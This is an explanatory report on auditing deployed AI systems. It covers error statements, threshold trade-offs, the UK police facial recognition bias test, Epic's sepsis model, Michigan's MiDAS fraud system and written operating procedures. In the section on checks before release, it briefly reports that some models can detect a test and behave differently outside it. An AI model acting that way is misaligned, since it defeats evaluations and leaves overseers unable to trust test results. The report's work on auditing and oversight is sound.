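# Auditing and explaining AI systems in use: independent auditors, outside scrutiny and documented errors

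## What it means for an AI system in use to be auditable

An AI system is auditable if an outsider can check it against stated criteria, using evidence that the outsider can obtain and trust. An audit is a systematic comparison of a system or organisation with stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a benefit payment, a job interview, a police visit or a medical scan, and a few large companies supply general-purpose models that others build into their products. The people who build and run these systems know the most about them but also have the most to lose from bad news, which is why it matters that someone else can check.

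Auditing is long established in accounting and product safety but new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside checking than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison is hard to dispute.

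In an invented example, a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. It uses a system bought from a software company to read each claim and flag some for a caseworker to check for fraud. The company is the developer because it builds the system, and the office is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

### Transparency, explanation, auditability and external scrutiny

Auditability, transparency, explanation and external scrutiny are different things, though people often treat them as one. Transparency means making information about a system available to people outside the organisation that holds it. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output. External scrutiny is all checking by outsiders, including audits, official inspection, research and journalism. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability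 from transparency and explainability. On its account, outsiders may be able to assess a system systematically even if it is neither transparent nor explainable in itself.

The invented office could have any one of the four without the others. Suppose it publishes the system's source code and full list of inputs on the city website but keeps no record of which claims the system flagged. The system is transparent, but nobody can later establish how it treated March's claims. Or suppose the office publishes nothing but sends each flagged claimant a letter with a reason, such as a recent change of address. The claimant has an explanation but can't tell whether it is faithful, meaning that the change of address actually caused the system to flag the claim.

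The office's system is auditable because the office has written down the error rate it will tolerate, logs every flag, and lodges a copy of the log with the city archive each night, and because its contract with the developer lets an auditor see everything. This is true even though the office publishes none of this, gives no reasons in its letters, and has not yet been visited by an auditor.

Outsiders can scrutinise an AI system without its operator's cooperation. A reporter could collect letters from several hundred claimants and find that the flags cluster in one neighbourhood, even if the office refuses every question. The news organisation ProPublica did comparable work on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues cite that investigation as one of the cases that prompted calls for AI auditing.

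Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing everything would fall short for the largest AI companies because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. Both reasons also apply to the benefits office. If it published the exact thresholds, dishonest claimants could stay just below them. An auditor can see the thresholds in confidence and report on them, but the public then has to take the auditor's word. Transparency still helps, because auditors get further when they start from good documentation.

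### Three conditions

An outsider needs criteria, evidence within reach, and grounds for believing that evidence. The clearest recent treatment concerns AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails with little supervision. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent must follow, and which version of it
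- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the matter, obtainable from named writers
- the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" clearly does not meet the definition of auditable. That definition adapts ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance work. Under the standard, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job.

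Zhao and colleagues apply the word "auditable" to claims, while Verma and colleagues apply it to systems. The narrower use is more practical, because a system can be auditable on one point and not on another. If the invented office said that its system was "accurate and fair", nobody could check that. It could instead say that no more than a stated share of the claims flagged by version 3 of the system in March turned out to be honest. That statement specifies a version, a period and a threshold, and an auditor could check it against the system's log and the caseworkers' findings.

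Those records must exist, and the auditor must be able to get them. But the office may delete logs after 30 days, or the developer's contract may treat them as trade secrets. In a teaching case that Zhao and colleagues work through, a firm loses an hour of its server log while moving data to new storage. The auditor can't reach a conclusion about an email from that hour and can only report which record is missing.

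How far an auditor can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Its policy is that each email with an attachment needs a permission, which a person approves beforehand and a separate authorisation server issues. On 6 March the firm's agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's own log contains a confirmation from a user in the chat window, so an auditor who read only that log would find an approval. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorisation server has no permission that covers it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month. Supporting the claim takes far more evidence, because the auditor must show that the records captured every such email and that each one complied.

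For the benefits office, the equivalent of the gateway might be the mailroom's register of incoming claims. If the register lists 10,000 claims for March and the system's log lists 9,400, the auditor knows that 600 are missing from the log, which the auditor could not have found from the log alone.

Some questions cannot be answered even with perfect records, such as what the person who clicked "approve" understood. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) cites a warning from earlier research that some of AI's effects on society are not suited to audits, and notes that some become visible only over a long period. Diakopoulos also stresses that audits provide information but do not guarantee that anyone acts on it. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) describes auditability as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

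### Audits and other kinds of check

An evaluation measures something about a system, such as how often it errs or what it can do. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal on what evaluation reports should contain, treats an evaluation as the test run during an audit. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a study of users, or adversarial testing (red-teaming), in which testers try to make the system fail. They might discover that the system never flags a claimant who splits one income into three small ones. That would be useful to the office, but it would not show how many of the month's 10,000 claims went wrong. Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. It normally rests on an audit, but many audits end without a certificate.

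Much of what is called AI auditing meets a looser standard than audits in other fields. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that dealt with audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. They compared these with aerospace certification, which requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the faults arise. They found large gaps, and 65.5% of the 58 documents proposed or conceptualised an audit approach without applying an existing one. Their database searches ended in November 2024, so some of this may have improved.

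Testing at the right level matters for the benefits office because its model could pass every test while the office's case-management software attached the flags to the wrong claimants. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which about 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3% assessed the full system.

Who conducts an audit matters as much as the method. The 2026 final draft of *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, from the international standards body ISO, distinguishes three types of audit. An organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself. Someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, conducts a second-party audit. An independent body, such as a certifier or a government authority, conducts a third-party audit. So the developer's tests of its own system are first-party, the office's tests of the product it bought are second-party,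 and an outside firm's audit of both is third-party.

AI policy writers sometimes use "third-party audit" differently. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, uses it for audits by journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with those they audit, which would exclude a firm that the office hires. The most useful definition here is an audit by a body that is neither the developer nor the deployer and has no stake in the result. When choosing an auditor, it is hard to decide whether a fee counts as a stake.

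The term "assurance" is also confusing because sources use it differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for technical checks and "assurance" for technical and process checks together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance level" for a grade of how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, credits first-party checks, in which organisations assess their own systems, with better access to the relevant material and, at that time, more mature methods. It concludes that these checks are unlikely to be enough, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

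### Why checks before release are not enough

Testing before release can catch faults before they reach people, and rare, dangerous situations need to be tested in advance, but a system in use changes after testing. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops for the US standards institute NIST and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They report that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, that many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, and that some models can detect a test and so may behave differently outside it. Their report collects practitioners' experience and does not measure how often each problem occurs.

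In the invented office, if the developer releases version 4 in May, the error figures for version 3 no longer describe the software in use. If a factory closes, thousands of first-time claimants may apply whose circumstances are unlike any in the system's training data. Even if the software stays the same, the office may make different mistakes in December than it made in March because caseworkers change how they use it. If the early flags were mostly right, some staff may stop reading the files closely and defer to the system, a habit that researchers call automation bias. Staff may also start to ignore all flags if the early ones were mostly wrong.

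Then the housing department asks for the list of flagged claimants so it can screen tenants, a use no one has tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says more generally that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings.

Audits become outdated for the same reasons. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They have the largest AI companies in mind. Findings about a benefits tool that is updated twice a year should stay accurate for longer, but the same rule suits them just as well. A finding about version 3 should expire when version 4 is released.

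### Who needs to know what

Five parties have a part in all this, and each needs different information.

| Party | In the invented example | What it needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The software company | How the system performs on the city's real claims, and what staff do with the flags |
| Deployer | The benefits office | How often the system errs on its own claims, what each update changes, and which uses the developer never tested |
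| Auditor | An outside body with no stake in the result | Which claim to check, against which criteria, and who wrote the records |
| Agency | The government body that oversees audits | Whether the auditor is competent and independent, and whether the office has fixed what the auditor found |
| Affected person | A claimant | That a system played a part, why it flagged the claim, and how to contest the outcome |

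No single party starts with all the information about an AI system in use. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that a developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers in their workshops complained that they could not see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. Even when parties are willing to share activity logs, the logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent.

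### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act bears on auditing mainly through its rules for high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues point to the articles on risk management (9), data governance (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logging (12), information for deployers (13), human oversight (14), document retention (18) and conformity (47). Article 72 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to have a plan for monitoring systems once they are on the market. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the national market surveillance authority.

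The high-risk duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, policing and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

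If the invented office were in the EU, its system would probably count as high-risk, and the office might have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. That deadline applies to systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin, unless the design changes significantly before then.

The Act would not give the office an outside auditor either. Notified bodies, the independent assessors that EU member states designate, can seek designation only for the kinds of system listed in the 2026 regulation, and the only Annex III systems on that list are biometric. Verma and colleagues' statement that notified bodies evaluate welfare systems along with other high-risk uses therefore looks too broad. Complying with the logging rule would not by itself make the office's claims checkable, because, as Zhao and colleagues note, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given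 claim.

### The order of work

The office and its developer first estimate and state how often the system errs. They write instructions telling staff how to handle those errors, keep records that an outsider can check, and explain individual decisions to claimants. Without these steps, an auditor has little to work with. The office then appoints an independent team and settles what the team will examine and what it may see. The team tests the system and reports its findings. A government agency oversees the auditors, and researchers, journalists and claimants also examine the system on their own initiative.

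Error estimates come first because an auditor needs a stated claim to check. Whether a system performs as claimed is one of the first questions on NTIA's list of audit questions, and an audit that only tests claims can be limited to that question. If the office has never stated how many honest claimants it expects to flag each month, an auditor can still count them but has no figure from the office to compare the count with.

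## Estimating and stating how often the system will be wrong

A system that flags cases can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case it flags wrongly, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but did not. In the invented benefits office, an honest claimant who gets a fraud check is a false positive, and a fraudulent claim that goes through unchecked is a false negative. The office needs to know both rates, because false positives harm claimants and false negatives cost the city money.

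Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and flags 5% of the honest ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. Statisticians call this share the precision or positive predictive value. It is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. A caseworker who hears only that the system catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims might expect most flags to be right.

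If p is the base rate (the share of all claims that are fraudulent), s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). This share depends heavily on the base rate. If the developer tested the same system on a file in which half the claims were fraudulent, about 95% of its flags would be right. So the developer cannot tell the office what share of flags will be right without knowing what share of the office's claims are fraudulent.

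### Thresholds and the trouble with accuracy

Most systems of this kind give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The office and the figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 60 | 99 | 38% | 98.6% |
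| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| Low | 97 | 1,188 | 8% | 88.1% |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | none | 99.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the system sorts correctly, is a poor guide when the system is looking for something rare. Here, a system that never flagged anything would have the highest accuracy. Comparing the rows shows the trade-off more clearly. Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more frauds but flags 396 more honest claimants, about 13 for each extra fraud. Lowering it from middle to low flags 99 more honest claimants for each extra fraud. How many honest claimants it is acceptable to flag is a policy question, so the office should set the threshold itself rather than leave it at the developer's default.

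Real figures are easy to misread for the same reason. The Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were right, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. That rate is so small because it divides the ten wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned, some three or four million. Neither figure covers the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

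The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive results from 4,006 police searches, or 2.02%. Many of the people police search for are presumably not in the database, so the other 98% of searches can't all be counted as errors, and the figure gives neither the system's sensitivity nor the share of its flags that are right.

### How many cases someone has to check

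To estimate an error rate, somebody has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases without relying on the system's output. At 95% confidence, the sample needs roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E² cases, where p is the expected error rate and E is the margin of error. For an error rate of about 2% and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to about 750 cases. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many, or about 3,000. The formula is approximate at low error rates. For example, 15 errors in 750 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 1.1% to 3.3%.

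If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n. With an error rate of p, the chance of getting all n cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 1%, which at 10,000 claims a month would mean 100 wrong results each month.

Missed fraud is the hardest part for the office to estimate. Its 9,415 unflagged claims contain ten frauds, and a random sample of 750 of them has a 44% chance of containing none. If the sample contains none, the upper limit on the miss rate under the 3/n rule is 0.4%, or about 38 missed frauds. The office could then say only that its system catches somewhere between 70% and 100% of fraud. It would learn more by sampling heavily from claims just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results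 to match the full month.

The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. If a sample of 750 includes 40 claimants from one neighbourhood and the system makes no errors on them, the true error rate for that neighbourhood could still be about 7%.

### The test of the UK police face search

British police identify people from CCTV stills and phone footage by searching the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test results for version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Few public bodies have published error rates in this much detail.

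The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 people recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The database held a picture of the person in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

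With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the person is absent, and all of those are wrong. The laboratory therefore used five thresholds and measured, at each one, how often the software found the right person and how often it returned candidates for someone who was absent.

| Threshold | Finds a person who is in the database | Returns a false match when the person is absent | The same, for Black women | The same, for White women |
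| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was 0.4% for Black men, so nearly all of the excess among Black people was among women. The rate was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the share of people the software correctly found now differed by race, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people.

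The press reported that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That ratio is correct at a threshold of 0.80, but it falls to about five at 0.70, where the system produces far more false positives for both groups. The ratio at 0.80 is also very uncertain, because the standard error of the White women's rate is as large as the rate itself. Giving the two rates and their threshold is more informative than giving the ratio.

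Repeated photographs of the same person also add less evidence than photographs of different people would. The standard error for the overall false positive rate at 0.80 is 0.5 points, about twice what it would be for 3,914 unrelated searches.

Error rates in police work are likely to differ from those in the laboratory's test. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, but CCTV stills often are not. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, which raises the false positive rate because every extra face is another chance of a false match. The laboratory also did not test the officers who review the candidate matches, and they might catch many of the errors.

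Who is falsely matched also depends on whom police search for. A false match falls on someone whose custody image is in the database, usually someone from the same group as the person sought. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. Police search for few Black women, so their share fell to 9% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to follow arrest figures, and White men had the largest share at 29%. Each search for a Black woman is still more likely to bring up an innocent one.

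### What the police and the Home Office did next

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before publication. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the order lasted only a month.

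The forces' argument may have had merit, because blurred images score lower and a high threshold could have removed many correct matches. In the laboratory's test, though, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced sensitivity by less than two points and removed most of the false positives. The decision should have depended on how many of the lost matches were correct, which Wilding and Boffey do not report.

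Home Office minister Hanson told Parliament in a written answer, *Biometrics* (2025), that ministers knew of the bias by October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, the association of the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, said the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

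The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office does say that, when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. Of the five thresholds the laboratory tested, only those at 0.80 or below reach that rate, and their false positive rates are 2.7% or more. The summary gives no false positive rate for the operational setting. It states only that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

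The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test by the laboratory reports that the replacement can be set so that it shows no significant variation between groups, but gives no rates. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the replacement as "without bias" and said that forces could have it from 2027.

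"Without bias" overstates what the summary reports. At 0.85, the old software also showed no significant variation in false positives, even though its rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. A test on 401 people can miss a difference of that size.

The Home Office also commissioned an inspection by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, which reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users searched with blurred images or images of several faces. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one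 possible match. If that figure is right, the system is running much closer to its old setting than to the stricter one of 2024.

No police force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence than finding no errors in a checked sample.

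### The Epic sepsis model

An earlier case in hospitals showed how far a developer's figures can be from local results. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

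At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, Epic's sepsis model caught 33% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and missed 1,709 patients. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and 12% of the alerts were right. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital does before turning the model on.

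Part of the gap arose because one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports that removing predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness lowered the original model's area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.47.

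Epic released a second version in 2022 that defined sepsis onset differently and relied less on antibiotic orders. It advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures describe the earlier version and should not count against the current one. A hospital that trains its own copy needs its own error rates, because no other hospital runs quite the same model.

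### What is harder for general-purpose models

All of these systems answer a narrow question with a right answer. Suppose the invented office also uses a general-purpose language model to summarise claimants' letters. An accurate summary can still leave out the one sentence that matters, and two careful caseworkers may disagree about whether that is an error. The office could count something narrower, such as summaries that omit an income stated in the letter. If it uses another model to count them, it also has to estimate that model's errors.

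The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the letters, contracts and medical questions that customers will put in, so it has no population of cases for which to estimate an error rate. A benchmark score gives the error rate only for the benchmark's questions. The office can better estimate the error rate for its own letters because it can sample them.

These models can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose two models are each right on 97% of single tries. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question. Over ten tries, the first model gets 97% of the questions right every time, and the second only about 74%. A caseworker can learn to avoid the questions the first model gets wrong, but the second could get any question wrong.

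Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 14% failure rate is not an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. The result still suggests that the office should run each test letter several times, with small changes in wording, and report how often the answer changes.

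### The error statement

In an error statement, a developer or deployer commits to figures that an auditor can check. The invented office's statement might look like this.

| Item | The office's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rates | Catches about 90% of fraudulent claims and flags about 5% of honest ones; about 15% of flags are right. Each figure has a range and the number of cases checked |
| Conditions | The threshold in use, the types of claim covered, and a base rate of about 1% |
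| Groups | Both error rates by age, sex and neighbourhood, with the number checked in each |
| Known failure types | Misses claimants who split one income into three small ones; often flags honest people who have just moved |
| Date | Claims received in March; caseworkers finished checking in May |
| Version | Version 3 |

The groups entry needs error rates, since the impact ratio common in hiring audits compares only how often a system selects people from each group. The software version also matters. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, so the laboratory's figures apply to the version the police use, not the one Cognitec now sells.

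Someone also has to be responsible for each entry. In the police case, *Police* (Jones, 2025), another minister's written answer, describes the Home Office as the system's provider and the forces as its users. The Home Office commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting their legal duty on equality. For the benefits office, the developer can supply the version and the known failure types, but only the office can supply the base rate.

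The EU AI Act will require much of this for high-risk systems once those duties begin. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the measures behind them in the instructions for use. Article 13 says what else those instructions must contain, including:

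- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- where appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups on whom the deployer will use the system
- information that helps the deployer interpret the output

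The two articles set no minimum accuracy, sample size or margin of error. A provider could probably comply by giving a single accuracy figure, even the kind that favours a system that flags nothing. The words "where appropriate" leave room to argue about when group rates are required. The instructions also go to the deployer, not the public. An office will still have to check its own claims to find out what share of its flags are right.

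### Gaming and lawsuits

Organisations object to publishing error rates mainly because they fear people will use them to cheat or to sue. The worry about cheating is justified for only some entries in the statement. A fraudster gains almost nothing from learning that the system misses 10% of fraud, but a good deal from learning that it misses split incomes. The office can publish its error rates, including those for groups, and disclose the failure types and the exact threshold only to its auditor. For face search, even the threshold seems safe to publish, since a suspect can't do much with knowing that it is 0.80 rather than 0.85.

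The worry about lawsuits is harder to dismiss, because a published gap between groups is evidence for a discrimination claim, and an organisation that never measured the gap has no such document to hand over. But keeping quiet about error rates gives limited protection. The Home Office's unpublished findings became public anyway, along with the record of the reversed threshold, which a former independent reviewer of police facial recognition, quoted by Wilding and Boffey, said was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. People can also sue without any published rate, as in the case that led to the Detroit facial recognition settlement.

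Organisations still have an incentive not to measure their systems' error rates. Voluntary publication strengthens it, because those that test carefully reveal their systems' errors while the others do not. Requiring every deployer to measure and publish error rates would remove most of that disadvantage. The Home Office now says that any such technology the police use must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias, but its announcement includes no requirement to publish the results.

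## Writing the handling of errors into operating procedures

An error statement does little good if the caseworker who opens a flagged claim has never seen it. Staff work from the operating procedure, the written instructions for using the system, so the procedure has to include instructions based on the error rates.

Staff who don't know how a system fails have little reason to doubt any single output, so they tend to treat it as fact. In the invented benefits office, they would be trusting flags that are wrong about 85% of the time. If no document describes a failure, nobody is responsible for watching for it, and when it happens the office can blame the product while the developer blames how the office used it.

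### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment claims, which seriously harmed claimants. In most cases, the computer also decided the case and set the penalty. The agency ended computer-only decisions in August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

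The most commonly quoted figure, 93%, comes from a first review of 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The review found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases it covered, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a US congressman, Sander Levin, demanded that the state review the rest. The state did so, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, which covers fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

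| Who decided the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings and set out to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. So MiDAS had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits for. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another cause, a fault in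 importing data that led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

Two written rules would have addressed the first two problems: an overpayment is not fraud without separate evidence of intent, and quarterly wages don't show which weeks a person worked. The import fault is harder to address this way, because an instruction to caseworkers would have helped only if it required a check that the records were complete.

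In the table, findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, but human checking may not be the reason. The agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received a different kind of case. Even with an investigator involved, the error rate was 44%, which is far too high. Missing instructions, deference to the computer or haste could explain it. MiDAS is strong evidence against letting a system make accusations on its own, but weaker evidence about what instructions would have achieved.

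Appeals did not catch the problem either. They had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. A safeguard that so few people use can't be the main check on a system's errors.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually put its reforms in writing. It agreed on the reforms with the plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, about 18 months after it had stopped the computer-only decisions, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

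### What the instructions need to contain

A usable procedure begins by stating the errors staff should expect, preferably as counts. "About 85 of every 100 flags will be on honest people" is easier to act on than a false positive rate of 5%.

The procedure then states what staff may and may not do with an output. In Michigan, the most important rule would have been that an overpayment could start a fraud inquiry but not decide its outcome. In the invented office, this part should forbid staff from passing the list of flagged claimants to the housing department.

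The procedure should next specify who checks each output and what evidence that person needs. "A caseworker reviews every flag" is a weak instruction, because a caseworker can comply by glancing at the screen and clicking. It should require evidence from outside the system, and managers have to allow time to find it. At 585 flags a month and 40 minutes per check, the work takes 390 hours, or about two and a half full-time caseworkers, so an office that assigns only one person is in effect deciding to leave most flags unchecked.

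The instructions also need to specify when staff should override the system, and overriding it should take no more effort than agreeing with it. If clearing a flag requires a supervisor's signature but confirming it takes one click, tired staff will confirm flags they should clear.

Before imposing any penalty, the office must tell the claimant about the suspicion and explain how to answer it. Because so few people appeal, the office should also recheck a sample of uncontested decisions.

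A rule for suspending the system needs a numerical limit on errors and a named person who decides when to suspend it. Otherwise staff will argue during a failure about whether it is serious enough, and some of them will have a stake in keeping the system running. British police chiefs might have kept their higher threshold for face searches despite the forces' complaints if a rule agreed beforehand had stated how many lost matches were acceptable.

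The last part lists who must be told when something goes wrong, and by when. The whole procedure for the invented office might fit on one sheet.

| Part | Instruction to staff (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Expected errors | Version 3 flags about 585 claims a month. About 495 of them are honest. It misses about ten frauds. It often flags people who have just moved, and it misses people who split one income into three |
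| Use | A flag opens a check of the file. It is not evidence of fraud. Do not stop, delay or cut a payment because of a flag, and do not share the list of flags |
| Check | Read the file before you open the system's reasons. To accuse anyone, you need a document from outside the system that shows a false statement, and separate evidence that the claimant knew it was false |
| Override | If you have no such document after ten working days, clear the flag. You can do this alone. An accusation needs a second caseworker's signature |
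| Notice and appeal | Write to the claimant before any decision. Say that a computer system flagged the claim, what you found, and how to reply within 30 days. Payment continues until someone new to the case has heard any appeal |
| Suspension | The head of fraud checks turns the flags off the same day if the system flags more than 700 claims in a month, if fewer than 10% of a month's flags prove right, or if the developer changes the version without a new error statement |
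| Who must know | Tell the developer within one working day and the city's auditor within three. Write to every claimant affected within ten. Report near misses as well |
| Owner | The head of fraud checks answers for these instructions and reviews them every six months |

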